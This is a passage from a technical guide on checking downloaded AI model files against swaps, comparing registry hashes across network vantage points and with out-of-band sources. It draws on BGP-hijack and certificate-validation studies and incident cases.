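At noon on Monday, an honest publisher uploads an improved version with the hash C. It has a new commit identifier and no history. By one o'clock all five vantage points list C. When the user checks on Monday evening, C has five votes but has been listed for only a few hours, so the user has to wait until Thursday afternoon.

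| Situation | User's file | Vantage points listing the same hash | Quorum duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack near the user | B | 0 of 5 | none | reject |
| Attack near the registry, Tuesday | B | 5 of 5 | 1 day | wait |
| Attack near the registry, Thursday afternoon | B | 5 of 5 | 3 days | accept, unless the stricter rule applies |
| New release, Monday evening | C | 5 of 5 | a few hours | wait |
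| New release, Thursday afternoon | C | 5 of 5 | 3 days | accept |

An attacker near the registry could also create a fake commit and present it as an update. For the first three days, the vantage points would show the same results as for a legitimate release, and the stricter rule wouldn't help because the commit has no history. A user who doesn't urgently need the new version can keep the old commit in the meantime. Otherwise, they need a hash from outside the registry.

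In *Whom You Gonna Trust?*, Merzdovnik, Falb and colleagues used three notary services to check the TLS certificates of 1,000 popular websites every day for a year, starting in January 2014. About 80% of the sites changed their certificate at least once. The services could take several days to accept a legitimate change, and until then it looked like an attack.

Perspectives also had trouble with its quorum. Its servers shut down or returned errors one after another during the year, until too few remained to reach the threshold. From then on, the system rejected every certificate, even though some servers still gave correct answers. Losing two of the five vantage points in the example has the same effect. If two of them miss even one hourly check at the same time, the quorum breaks and the three days start again.

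It helps to monitor the vantage points themselves. It also helps to show a missing answer separately from a contradictory one, because a server that is down is not evidence of an attack.

### How likely the comparison is to miss a swap

A simple model can estimate the benefit of extra vantage points. It assumes that a user has received a swapped file and raises the alarm if the hash from even one of *n* vantage points differs from the file's. The user misses the swap only if all *n* list the swapped file's hash, which can happen in two ways.

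With probability *s*, the swap lies upstream of every vantage point, meaning that the altered listing reaches all of them. The user then misses it for certain. With probability 1 − *s*, it lies elsewhere, and each of the other paths is affected independently with probability *p*. All *n* are then affected with probability *p*^*n*. Adding the two cases gives

P(miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*^*n*.

The following results use *s* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.1. These values are illustrative and don't come from any measurement.

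| Vantage points | Chance of missing the swap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1.99% |
| 4 | 1.0099% |
| 10 | 1.00000001% |

Adding a second vantage point removes most of the risk. Going from 4 to 10 lowers it by about one hundredth of a percentage point, because the second term is already close to zero at 4 and the first doesn't depend on *n*. This agrees with the advice of Wendlandt and colleagues.

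The assumed *s* is probably far too low for models. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account, or edits the registry's database for everyone, is upstream of every vantage point. If half of all swaps were upstream, the user would miss at least 50% of all swaps, however many vantage points they used. The formula also ignores history, which can detect some upstream swaps. It doesn't account for selective substitution by the registry either, where the vantage points may see the genuine hash.

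With the same illustrative values, using a quorum of four out of five instead of an alarm at any disagreement raises the chance of a miss from 1.00% to 1.05%, but the check keeps working when one vantage point fails. If each had a 5% chance of being offline, a rule that required all five answers would fail 23% of the time, and a rule that required four would fail 2.3%. For most users, this added reliability is worth the slightly higher chance of a miss, as long as they still investigate the one vantage point that disagrees.

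### What makes vantage points independent

The term *p*^*n* is correct only if attacks on different paths are independent. Five vantage points that share a single route to the registry detect attacks no better than one, so with the values above the chance of a miss is 10.9% instead of 1.0%. Three things determine how much the vantage points share.

The provider is the company that runs the machine or the connection. Anyone who gets into a hosting company's network can interfere with all the servers there, so renting servers from different companies is better than renting several from one.

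The route is the chain of networks between the vantage point and the registry. Two hosting companies may buy their connection from the same larger network, and an attacker who is in that network, or who sends it false routes through BGP, affects both. Routes always join near the registry. Tools such as `traceroute` list many of the routers on each route, which gives a rough idea of where two routes join.

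Each vantage point should use its own local DNS resolver, the server that looks up addresses for a machine. If vantage points on three continents share a resolver, they can all receive the same false address. DoubleCheck leaves the lookup to the Tor exit for the same reason. Addresses may differ between regions even when nothing is wrong, because large services spread their traffic over many servers, but the hash for a fixed commit should be the same everywhere.

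A commercial VPN carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, called an exit. Each exit counts as one vantage point. Switching exits takes one click, but a second exit from the same company adds less than an exit from another company would. The same company controls both exits, and they may be in one data centre even if the VPN's menu lists them in different places, in which case they share a provider, a route and often a resolver.

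A cheap and fairly good combination is a home connection, a mobile connection from a different operator, a rented server abroad and a request through Tor. None of these helps if malicious software on the user's computer changes what the screen shows, so the user should read at least one result on another device.

### What to do when the values disagree

If the hashes differ, the user should first check the revision and file name in every query. The commit identifier is easy to leave out, and Hugging Face's JavaScript library then uses `main` without warning.

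If the disagreement persists, its pattern indicates where the problem lies:

- Every vantage point lists A, and the user's file has the hash B. If the user's own connection also shows the listing A, the download is damaged or someone changed the file in storage or on its way from there. If it shows B, the likeliest place is near the user, perhaps in a company proxy. A new download over a different network is the natural next test.
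- One vantage point differs from the user and all the others. That vantage point, or its path, is the likeliest culprit, and with a quorum of four out of five the user may still accept the file. They should repeat the query first.
- The vantage points split into groups, for example by region. This suggests interference with routing or DNS, or different data on different servers of the registry. Neither hash should count as verified, even if one has a majority.
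- All of them agree with the user today but listed another hash for the same commit last week. This points to an attack near the registry or inside it.

Wendlandt and colleagues give particular weight to cases where some notaries still see a server's old key while the user receives a new one. The server has probably not changed its key, so their example policy labels this a likely attack. The inference is stronger for model hashes at a fixed commit, since those hashes should not change.

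In the last two cases, querying the registry again won't show which file is genuine. The user needs a hash from the publisher through another channel, and should report the discrepancy to both the publisher and the registry. The report will be much more useful if it includes the commit identifier, the time of each query, the network it came from and the address that answered. The suspicious file is also worth keeping, unopened, because once the attack ends the registry will list A to everyone again, and the user's copy may be the only one left to examine.

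## How many network attacks the comparison catches

No published study appears to have measured how often comparing model hashes across networks detects a swapped file. The closest evidence comes from certificate authorities, which issue TLS certificates to websites. Before issuing a certificate, an authority must now check from several networks that the applicant controls the domain.

To check that an applicant controls a domain, a certificate authority typically gives the applicant a random value to put on the domain's web server, then fetches it. The site may not have a certificate yet, so the fetch often uses an unencrypted connection. An attacker can divert that connection with a BGP hijack, in which a network falsely announces that it can reach the site's addresses. The attacker then returns the value and gets a certificate for someone else's domain. If the authority repeats the check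 from other places, some requests will probably reach the real server, which doesn't have the value, and the authority can refuse to issue the certificate.

### Simulated attacks on a million domains

In *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (2023), Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues tested this defence as used by Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority. They sampled 10,000 certificates a day from its logs between April and August 2022, covering over a million domains. For each domain, they looked up every address that an authority might contact, including the DNS servers' addresses, which took about 31 billion queries. They then used a map of how networks connect to simulate hijacks of these addresses by 1,000 randomly chosen networks.

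They express the result as resilience, which for a given domain is

1 − (attacking networks that could obtain a certificate) / (attacking networks tried).

A resilience of 88% means that 880 of the 1,000 networks couldn't deceive enough vantage points. This is a share of possible attack locations, and real attackers can choose a favorable one, so the share of real attacks that fail may be lower. Against thirteen networks with a history of hijacking, the median resilience was 69%, compared with 39% for a single vantage point.

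With one vantage point, the median domain had a resilience of 76% against the random networks. Let's Encrypt used its own data centre and three vantage points rented from Amazon, in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt. It allowed one of the three to disagree. The table shows the median resilience under that rule and under a stricter one.

| Vantage points | One may disagree | All must agree |
|---|---|---|
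| Let's Encrypt's deployment | 88.6% | 96.5% |
| plus two more at Amazon | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| plus two more at other cloud companies | 97.5% | 99.3% |

The stricter rule added about eight points without any new machines. Two of the three rented vantage points were in the United States, so when only Frankfurt reached the real server, its result did not count under the looser rule. A user who accepts four votes out of five has the same problem if four of the five vantage points are in one country.

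Using other cloud companies helped because their networks connect to different neighbours. Two Amazon data centres shared on average 34% of their neighbouring networks, and two Microsoft data centres shared 78%. An Amazon and a Google data centre shared only 10%.

These figures also allow a rough test of whether vantage points fail independently. If 24% of attackers deceive a single point and points fail independently, 0.24⁴, or about 0.3%, should deceive all four. In the simulation, 3.5% did, roughly ten times as many. Comparing medians is crude, but the result suggests that some attackers are well enough connected to deceive most vantage points at once.

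The median resilience of Let's Encrypt's deployment was 94.6% when attackers could target only the web server, but fell to 75.6% when they could also target the DNS servers. It rose back to 88.6% with RPKI, a system in which the holders of internet addresses sign records of which network may announce them. Much of the protection therefore depends on other organisations' routing security, which a user comparing hashes can't control.

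### Attacks staged on the real internet

Simulations may get the routes wrong, so real attacks are a useful check on them. For *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let’s Encrypt* (2021), Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues staged 62 hijacks through a research network that lets academics make real BGP announcements. They owned both the victim's domain and the attacker's server, and no outside users were affected.

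| Rule for issuing a certificate | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| One data centre decides | 48% |
| One of three remote vantage points may disagree | 67% |
| All must agree | 94% |

In one test, the victim was at the University of Wisconsin and the attacker at Northeastern University. Let's Encrypt's own data centres and the Frankfurt vantage point connected to the attacker. The vantage points in Oregon and Ohio still reached the real server, so they detected the attack and the certificate request failed. A user therefore can't know in advance which vantage point will detect an attack.

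Four of the 62 attacks deceived every vantage point, and in those four the attacker had much better network connections than the victim. Four vantage points that failed independently would have missed about 7% of the attacks, close to the actual 6%, so this experiment shows less of the shared weakness than the simulation. The experiment used only a few locations, though, so the larger simulation is probably the better guide.

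Birge-Lee and colleagues also traced the routes from the three rented vantage points to a sample of real domains. For 20% of domains, all three routes passed through the same networks. Ohio and Oregon shared a route for 39% of domains, compared with 28% for Ohio and Frankfurt.

### Hijacks that reach every vantage point

In all these attacks, the attacker announced exactly the same block of addresses as the real owner. Each network then had two routes and often took the shorter one, so some networks reached the owner and others reached the attacker. The comparison works because of this split.

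An attacker can avoid the split by announcing a smaller block of addresses inside the owner's. Routers always use the more specific route, so almost all internet traffic for those addresses usually goes to the attacker. Every vantage point then reaches the same false server, and the false hash passes the quorum check. Cimaszewski and colleagues excluded these attacks from their resilience figures, so even the 99.3% result does not cover them.

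Another defence is that many networks ignore announcements for blocks smaller than a /24 (256 addresses), so an owner who already announces blocks of that size is normally safe. RPKI records can also set a minimum block size, which lets other networks reject anything smaller. But Cimaszewski and colleagues found that only 29% of domains were immune through one of these two measures. They estimated that the share could rise to 62% if networks everywhere enforced RPKI and owners set the size limits correctly.

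A new block in the global routing system is easy to see, and public services such as RIPEstat record when it appeared. A user who suspects an attack can look up the registry's address in one of them. Older hash records also help.

### What certificate authorities now have to do

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, made checks from several networks compulsory with *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). No member voted against it. Its stated aim is to make hijacks of equally specific address blocks harder, and the measurements cover the same kind of attack.

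The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* raise the number of remote vantage points in stages. They come on top of the authority's main one.

| From | Minimum number of remote vantage points |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2, but the authority could issue a certificate despite disagreement |
| 15 September 2025 | 2, with a binding quorum |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 |

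As of October 2026, an authority needs at least four vantage points. One may disagree if it uses two to five, and two may disagree if it uses six or more. Since March 2026, the vantage points that agree must also come from at least two of the regions used for allocating internet addresses.

The vantage points must be at least 500 km apart and can't share a DNS cache. A user can adopt both rules with little effort.

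The requirements count vantage points by distance and allow them all to be at the same cloud company. This looks like a weakness, because adding two vantage points at other companies raised resilience to 97.5%, while adding two at Amazon raised it only to 94.6%. A user setting up a few of their own should probably spread them over several companies first, then consider the exact distances.

### How an attacker on the route gets past TLS

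An attacker who diverts a model download still has to get past TLS, for example by deceiving a certificate authority's domain check to obtain a certificate. Authorities now run this check from several networks, which makes it harder to deceive with a hijack that affects only part of the internet. An attacker who still succeeds has probably diverted most of the authority's vantage points, and might well divert the user's at the same time. A separate hash comparison therefore adds less protection, because both checks tend to fail against the same well-connected attackers.

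However, the certificate can remain valid after the hijack ends, so an attacker can use it later on a small network, for instance against one company. Vantage points elsewhere then reach the real registry and get the genuine hash, so comparing hashes helps even though the certificate authority's own check has already failed.

Whoever controls a company's inspection proxy doesn't need such a certificate and can change both a model file and its listing. The 2014 study *Analyzing Forged SSL Certificates in the Wild*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, examined over 3 million connections to Facebook and found substitute certificates on 0.2% of them, or about 6,000. Most of these certificates came from antivirus programs and company filters, and some from malware.

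The share may be quite different today, and people probably download models from company networks more often than they visit Facebook from them. A second computer in the same office doesn't help if it uses the same proxy, but a phone on a mobile network does, as long as its traffic doesn't go back through the company's network.

A company cache that has saved an altered file can keep delivering it after the attack ends. TLS doesn't prevent this, because it protects the user's connection to the cache and doesn't check whether the stored file is genuine.

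If the company caches only the large files and passes other requests on to the registry, comparing the file's hash with the registry's listing will reveal the altered copy. If the cache also stores listings, the user needs to check the hash from a network outside the company.

### Two cases of files swapped on the network

In February 2022, attackers stole about $2 million from users of KLAYswap, a Korean cryptocurrency exchange. KLAYswap's website loaded a program file from servers belonging to another company, Kakao. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* that the attackers hijacked the route to those servers, which let them obtain a valid certificate for Kakao's domain. Because the certificate was valid, TLS gave no warning when the attackers sent KLAYswap's users an altered file that redirected their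 transactions.

Comparing the file's hash across networks would probably have missed this attack while it was happening. The Internet Society's *KlaySwap* (2022) shows that the attackers announced more specific address blocks, including a /24 (256 addresses) inside Kakao's /21 (2,048 addresses). These routes spread through the global routing table, so most vantage points would have connected to the attackers. Those vantage points might still have received the genuine file if the attackers sent the altered one only to people coming from KLAYswap, but a user couldn't count on that.

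Waiting would have worked better. The false routes were active for about three hours, so a rule that required a hash to hold quorum for a day would have rejected the altered file. An older record would also have shown that the file had changed, but Kakao's file had no version number in its address, so the change could have been an ordinary update. An ordinary update can't change a model file at a fixed commit.

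In the other case, a China-aligned group called StormBamboo broke into an internet provider and changed its DNS answers for selected customers. When those customers' programs looked for updates, they connected to the attackers' server and received malicious software. The group targeted programs that fetched updates without encryption and didn't properly check signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *APT Group StormBamboo Attacks ISP Customers Via DNS Poisoning* describes these findings by the security firm Volexity, published in August 2024.

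Comparing hashes across networks would very likely have exposed this swap, because users of other providers received the genuine update. The comparison would have failed only if the group also controlled the other networks compared. TechRepublic's *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Spread Malware via Updates* quotes a researcher who said it was unknown whether the group had compromised other providers.

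TLS should have stopped this attack as well, and it would normally stop the same attack on downloads from a registry such as Hugging Face. *StormBamboo uses internet service providers to deploy DNS poisoning campaign*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, recommends DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records. DNSSEC helps against a dishonest internet provider only if the user's own machine, or a resolver outside that provider, checks the signatures. Cimaszewski and colleagues found complete DNSSEC protection on 5.6% of domains.

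### How far the results apply to model downloads

The measurements are most relevant to a localised hijack of the route to a registry. The attacker must deceive enough vantage points in different parts of the internet, as they would to deceive a certificate authority. A user comparing hashes has some extra protection, because the attacker must also reach the user's own connection and have a valid certificate.

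Large registries probably do better than the median domain in the simulation, which covered many small websites. Delivery networks keep copies of a site in many regions, and Cimaszewski and colleagues note that the shorter routes to these copies make hijacks harder. Vantage points in different regions may also contact different servers, so a hijack of the servers used in Europe might leave vantage points in Asia unaffected. Nobody appears to have measured these effects for Hugging Face or ModelScope.

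The study leaves out many attacks near the user, because someone who controls a Wi-Fi network, an office proxy or a local provider doesn't need a BGP hijack. Comparing hashes should detect nearly all of these attacks.

A user who compares hashes from five well-separated vantage points and investigates every disagreement could reasonably hope to be safe from over 90% of the networks that might attempt a localised hijack. This estimate is extrapolated from the certificate results, and it doesn't apply to hijacks of more specific address blocks.

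### False alarms and load

Let's Encrypt's records also show how often the comparison fails without an attack. Birge-Lee and colleagues analysed 451 million domain checks from 20 days in September 2020. In 1.2% of them, the main vantage point succeeded but at least one remote vantage point failed.

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| The DNS lookup failed | 52.6% |
| The connection failed | 24.3% |
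| The server gave an unexpected answer | 21.1% |
| Let's Encrypt had an internal error | 2.0% |

Many of the DNS failures affected new or recently moved websites, whose DNS servers didn't yet all give the same answers. Some connections failed because a site's defences classified the simultaneous requests as a small attack, or because its firewall accepted connections only from Let's Encrypt's main data centres. Allowing one remote vantage point to disagree halved the number of failed certificate requests, and most of the other applicants succeeded when they tried again. In the end, disagreements prevented only 0.65% of certificates from being issued.

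A registry seldom moves to new addresses, so the DNS problems should be much rarer for models. Blocked connections are more likely to affect model checks too, since a registry may limit requests from cloud servers or Tor, but they result in a missing hash rather than a different one.

Distinguishing a failed query from a different hash matters because real swaps are presumably very rare. Suppose one download in a million is swapped, and users treat any failed query as a possible attack. At a failure rate of 1.2%, a million checks would produce 12,000 false alarms for one real swap, and users would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Raising an alarm only for a different hash for the same file and commit would remove most of the false ones.

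The extra traffic was small. At about 20 certificates per second, Let's Encrypt exchanged around 0.5 megabits per second with each remote vantage point, or roughly 3 kB per certificate.

Even so, few people have used such systems for their own connections. *Forced Perspectives* (Bates, Pletcher and colleagues, 2014) evaluated Convergence, which extended the Perspectives approach to web certificates, and reported slow adoption. A person who wants to compare model hashes this way will probably have to run the queries themselves.

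## Getting the hash from a source outside the registry

If an attacker has edited the registry's record or taken over the publisher's account, the registry shows the altered file's hash to users on every network. To detect this, the user needs an out-of-band hash, which is a reference hash from a channel the attacker doesn't control. Some developers publish one. Other sources look independent but copy their hashes from the registry.

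### A test for independence

If a single account, server or key would let an attacker change both the file and the reference hash, the comparison can't detect an attacker who controls it.

The graphics program bbsolver fails this test because its GitHub release contains both the program and its hashes (`SHA256SUMS.txt`). *bbsolver* (2026), the paper that describes the program, acknowledges that anyone able to replace the program could replace the hashes too. The project therefore also relies on users being able to rebuild the program from source and hash the result. Users of AI models rarely have that option, because rebuilding the weights would mean repeating the training.

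The table applies the test to the sources that a model user is likely to find.

| Source of the reference hash | What would let an attacker change both |
|---|---|
| Model card on the same registry | the publisher's account, or the registry's database |
| Publisher's website or documentation | a staff login that opens both the website and the registry account |
| Hash in a program's code | a login that opens both the code repository and the registry account |
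| Publisher's upload on a second registry | a computer that is logged in to both registries |
| Torrent link posted elsewhere | a computer that is logged in to both the registry and the account that posted the link |
| Colleague's copy | the registry alone, if the colleague downloaded the file after the attack began |
| Archived page or earlier record | nothing, if it predates the attack and the attacker can't edit it |

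An attacker who has broken into only the registry can make a tampered model match the hash from the model card or a colleague's recent copy, but not the hashes from the other sources. An attacker inside the publisher's company is harder to detect, because one employee's computer may have access to the website, the code and both registries.

The hash also has to reach the user unaltered. A company proxy that decrypts traffic could change it, so a user behind one should read the hash on a phone over a mobile network.

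### Hashes from the publisher

Publishing hashes in several places on the registry doesn't make them independent. NotchLive's *whisperkit coreml*, a Hugging Face page for speech-recognition models, lists SHA-256 hashes in its model card, a catalogue file and a checksum file. Anyone who takes over the account can change all three. NotchLive's app checks the archive and every file in it before installation, but this protects against such an attacker only if the app already contains the expected hashes.

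The publisher's website is a better place to get the hash. Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues, in *Towards Usable Checksums* (2018), studied the case where a developer's site shows the hash and another company's server holds the file. Comparing the downloaded file's hash with the one on the site then detects tampering by that company or by someone who has broken into its server. They cite two popular downloads that attackers altered, adding ransomware to the file-sharing program Transmission and a backdoor to the Linux Mint operating system. They also point out that the hash doesn't help if a malicious website administrator links to an altered file.

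In November 2024, Meta added a `verify-download` command to Llama Stack, its toolkit for applications that use Llama models. Bharambe (2024) explains in *llama-stack/llama_stack/cli/model/verify_download.py* that writing very large files to disk can subtly corrupt them. The command is separate from the download because checking the model with 405 billion parameters takes several minutes.

According to the code in Meta's *Add a verify-download command to llama CLI*, the command opens `checklist.chk` in the model's folder, computes the MD5 hash of each file listed there, and reports missing files and mismatches. It ignores extra files. It also doesn't return an error code after a mismatch, so an automated script might continue anyway.

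The command does what Meta designed it to do, but it fails the independence test because the checklist is in the same folder as the weights. If the user first replaces the checklist with a copy from a separate source, the command can detect tampering.

**Hashes in code.** OpenAI's Python package for Whisper, its speech-recognition model, hashes the model after downloading it and stops with an error if the SHA-256 differs from the value in the package's code. This check stops an attacker who can replace only the weights. The user still has to trust the package, and a new version can change the hashes.

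Valin's *download_model.sh* downloads a model for the Opus audio format and stops if the SHA-256 hash is wrong. But if the computer doesn't have the `sha256sum` program, the script prints a notice and skips the check. Stopping would be safer, since few people read the messages of a script that seems to have worked.

The French developer **Mistral AI** has published hashes in its documentation, but only for older models. Its *Model weights* page has a table of 32 releases up to July 2025. Fourteen of them, the latest from July 2024, have an MD5 hash for an archive of the raw weights. For releases after July 2024, the table has only a link to Hugging Face.

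Mistral AI's *Models Overview* includes newer models such as Mistral Large 4 but contains no hashes. It now lists every model with an MD5 value in the older table as deprecated or retired, so neither page provides a reference hash for a current Mistral model.

Mistral is only one developer, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is. For any other model, the likely places to find a hash are the developer's documentation, code repository and release announcement. If none of them has one, the user can ask the developer for it, using contact details from outside the registry.

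### Second registries and torrents

Some publishers upload the same model to two registries. For example, the download program hubdl can fetch Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct under the same name from Hugging Face or ModelScope. It reads the SHA-256 from the Git LFS record on Hugging Face and from the `Sha256` field on ModelScope, so the user can download the model from one registry and check it against the other's listing without a second download.

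Each registry has its own history, so revisions can't be matched by commit identifier. The default branches also have different names, `main` on Hugging Face and `master` on ModelScope. The user has to match files by name and size, then compare the hashes. A mismatch may just mean that the publisher has updated one registry and not yet the other.

ModelScope may also help with small files, such as the configuration or the chat template. Hugging Face lists only Git's SHA-1 for these, while ModelScope usually supplies a SHA-256, according to hubdl's documentation. When it does, the user gets a stronger hash from a different company.

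The value of a match between the registries depends on who runs them and who uploaded the files. Alibaba runs ModelScope and develops Qwen, so for a Qwen model, ModelScope is a good check against a break-in at Hugging Face but a poor one against a break-in at Alibaba. The user should also confirm that the account on the second registry belongs to the publisher. If a stranger copied the model from Hugging Face after an attack, both registries will list the altered file's hash. A mirror doesn't count as a second registry, because it only passes on another registry's files and listings.

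Users can also check the files against a torrent link. A torrent divides the files into pieces and lists a hash for each piece, and the link contains a hash of that list. The torrent program can therefore reject an altered piece no matter who sent it. To make users accept an altered file, an attacker has to change the link, for instance by taking over the social media account where the publisher posted it.

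A user who has already downloaded the files from the registry may not need to download them again. Most torrent programs can check existing files against the list of pieces if the user points them to the right folder. This works only if the torrent's files are byte-for-byte identical to the registry's. Older torrents use the weaker SHA-1.

### Colleagues' copies and earlier records

A colleague's copy is useful mainly if it is old. Suppose an attacker replaces a file on the registry in September. A colleague who downloaded the same revision in March has the genuine file, and its hash will differ from that of a copy downloaded in October. A colleague who also downloaded it in October probably has the altered file, as does anyone whose copy came from the same company cache after the swap.

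A web archive can also supply the hash, since a saved copy of a large file's Hugging Face page preserves the SHA-256 from the day it was archived. Archives are unlikely to have saved the pages of obscure models, though. Users can ask an archive to save the page when they download the model, but this mostly helps people who download it later.

*Public Battery Field Data* (2026), a survey of research datasets, shows how to make such a record. The researchers downloaded 37 datasets and hashed all 7,209 files. The hosts had published hashes for 5,935 of these and for 109 files inside archives, and all the hashes matched. The researchers recorded their own hashes for the remaining 1,274 files, about 18%, so that later users can check that they have the same version.

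The 5,935 matches are weak evidence against tampering, because each host supplied both the file and the hash. The recorded hashes will be more useful in future, when anyone can compare them with new ones to discover whether a host has changed a file, by mistake or otherwise. For three of the datasets, the host rebuilds the download archive at every request, so the archive's hash may change even though the files inside are the same. In that case, the user should hash the files instead.

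For models, hubdl already creates most of a usable record. Its manifest has one line per file, with the size, the SHA-256 and the path, and a dash where the registry gave no hash. Later, the user can run it with `--verify-only --offline` to check the folder against the manifest without contacting the registry. Two gaps are easy to close:

- The manifest is inside the model's folder, where anyone who tampers with the files could edit it. The user should keep a copy on another machine.
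- The dashes leave some files without a hash. The user can compute the SHA-256 of these files and add it.

The hashes in a manifest come from the registry on the day of the download. They detect later changes, but if the registry was already listing an altered file that day, the manifest contains the altered file's hash.

### LocalAI's copied hashes

LocalAI, a program for running models on one's own hardware, has a list of models that users can install. The entry for Einstein-v6.1-Llama3-8B gives the file's name, SHA-256 and Hugging Face address. The list is on GitHub, so this looks like a hash from outside the registry.

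But an automated account regularly updates the hashes. LocalAI's *chore(model-gallery): update checksum (#5422)* (2025) did so in May 2025, and LocalAI's *chore(model-gallery): update checksum (#7248)* (2025) did so in November. The updates continued into 2026. The update script reads the new hashes from Hugging Face's metadata. It downloads the file and computes a SHA-256 only if the metadata doesn't have one.

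A changed hash on the registry could therefore reach the list as follows:

1. An attacker takes over the account of the volunteer who converted a model and uploads an altered file under the same name. Hugging Face's listing changes from A to B.
2. LocalAI's list still has A. Anyone who compares the new file with the list sees a mismatch, so for now the list detects the swap.
3. The update script runs, reads B from Hugging Face and reports it as the new hash.
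4. The automated account proposes replacing A with B. The message mentions only "Checksum updates in gallery/index.yaml".
5. Once the change is in the list, the altered file matches and the warning disappears.

The script first checks Hugging Face's security scan and stops if the scan has flagged the repository. This gives some protection against files with obvious malicious code, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Fogel and colleagues' altered chat templates, which the scans didn't flag.

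A human reviewer would see one string of 64 digits replace another, which doesn't show whether the file was improved or attacked. To find out, the reviewer would have to find the commit on Hugging Face that changed the file, look for the publisher's explanation, and confirm it somewhere that the publisher's Hugging Face account doesn't control. Volunteers who convert models often have no public channel besides Hugging Face. Both 2025 changes list a maintainer as co-author, but this doesn't show whether anyone investigated the new hashes.

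The address in the Einstein entry doesn't include a commit identifier, so any new file uploaded under the same name will no longer match the recorded hash. This is presumably why LocalAI needs the script. If each address included a fixed commit, the hash should never change, and the script could raise an alarm if it did.

The list still has some value as a record of earlier hashes. Git keeps old versions, so a user can look up the hash an entry had last month. If the hash has changed, the user can ask why before installing the model.

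### How people compare hashes by hand

An independent hash helps only if the user compares it properly, and few people compare hashes at all. In a survey of 2,000 US internet users by Cherubini and colleagues, 71% said they downloaded programs from sources where someone could have altered the files, but only 1.7% checked what they downloaded. When asked what they would do with a hash on a download page, 5.2% chose the option of using it to verify the file.

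The researchers then explicitly asked 40 people to verify the hashes of their downloads, and used an eye tracker to record where they looked. On a fake download page, the hash only partly matched that of the corrupted file, and more than a third of the participants missed the difference. Participants looked mostly at the first digits, and those who missed the difference tended to have looked at fewer points in the hash.

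Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues (2020) found in *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification* that participants' eyes typically moved back and forth about ten times between the hash on the page and the one on their screen. This is tiring, and people who do it for every file in a large model will probably start to skip digits.

Forty people is a small sample, and people who run AI models may be more careful than most. But larger studies of hash comparison support the same conclusion. Cherubini and colleagues cite an online experiment by Dechand and colleagues in which 1,047 participants missed over 10% of attacks when the values were in hexadecimal, the usual format for file hashes.

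An attacker can exploit this. Cherubini and colleagues give the example of an altered file whose hash starts with the same ten digits as the genuine file's. At the speed assumed earlier for eight digits, finding such a file would take about two and a half days, which is not long for an attack on a popular model.

A program that compares all the digits removes this problem. The researchers built a Chrome extension that finds hashes on a download page, computes the hash of the downloaded file and warns the user if they differ. In a four-month trial with 134 people, the extension significantly reduced errors. However, only about 0.02% of the download pages in the trial had a hash. Almost 89% of the participants hadn't noticed hashes, didn't know what they were for or didn't know how to use them.

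The researchers also propose that web links include the expected hash, so that the browser can check every download automatically. They would do this by extending subresource integrity, an existing web standard that lets browsers check scripts that a page loads from other servers.

People who download models can automate the check by saving the reference hash in a text file and running `sha256sum -c`. HfHub.Download can make the same comparison as part of the download. Neither tool checks whether the reference hash came from a source independent of the file.

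### A comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user has a copy of Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.3, a Mistral model, from Hugging Face and wants to check it against Mistral's documentation.

1. Find the value. The table in Mistral's *Model weights* page gives the MD5 `471a02a6902706a2f1e44a693813855b`. The user opens the page again on a phone and sees the same value.
2. Confirm which file it covers. The row names two versions, v0.1 and v0.3, and the MD5 is for an archive of raw weights, so it can't be compared with individual files on Hugging Face. *mixtral 8x22B Instruct v0.3 original*, a page there for a copy of the model, gives the archive's name as `mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.3.tar` and its source as a Mistral download server.
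3. Download that archive and let a program compare all 32 digits:

```
echo "471a02a6902706a2f1e44a693813855b  mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.3.tar" | md5sum -c
```

4. If the command prints "OK", unpack the archive without loading the model. Compute the SHA-256 of each file and compare it with that of the corresponding file from Hugging Face. If the two sets use different formats, the weights need a number-by-number comparison instead.
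5. Record the result: the Hugging Face commit identifier, the file names, both kinds of hash, the date, and where the MD5 value came from. Keep this record on another machine.

If the files in step 4 match, an attacker would have had to alter the copy on Hugging Face, the archive on Mistral's server and the value in the documentation. Mistral controls the last two, so a match is strong evidence against a break-in at Hugging Face but much weaker evidence against one at Mistral. Using MD5 gives an outside attacker little help, though a dishonest publisher could exploit its weaknesses.

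Downloading the archive takes over six hours at 100 megabits per second. According to Mistral, the model has 140.6 billion parameters, which comes to about 281 GB at two bytes each. A user whose software accepts the raw format might reasonably run the model from the archive and ignore the Hugging Face copy. If Mistral's documentation listed a SHA-256 for each file on Hugging Face, the user could skip downloading the archive, and the check would take only as long as hashing the files they already had.

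## What the checks detect when the registry is compromised

An attacker who has broken into the registry may be able to change a model file, its listed hash, or both, either for all users or only for some. These choices determine which reference hashes reveal the tampering.

### Five compromises and four reference hashes

In each case below, the genuine file has hash A, but the user has downloaded an altered file with hash B. The user can compare B with the hash the registry lists on their own connection, the hashes it lists on several other networks, a hash the publisher shared outside the registry, and a hash someone recorded before the attack.

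If the attacker changes only the stored file, the registry still lists A, so comparing the downloaded file's hash with any of the four references reveals the change. Querying other networks adds nothing, because the listing on the user's own connection is already correct. The main risk is that the user never computes the hash.

If the attacker also changes the listing for everyone, all the vantage points return the same wrong value, B. This is case *s* in the formula for the chance of missing a swap. The publisher's documentation still has A, and so do the user's notes if they cover the same commit. Vantage points that stored A last month would also reveal the change, but only through those records.

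The attacker can instead alter the file and its listing only for certain users, such as one company. A victim again finds hash B for both. Vantage points outside the targeted group still get hash A, so comparing hashes across networks reveals the change, as does checking against the out-of-band hash or the earlier record.

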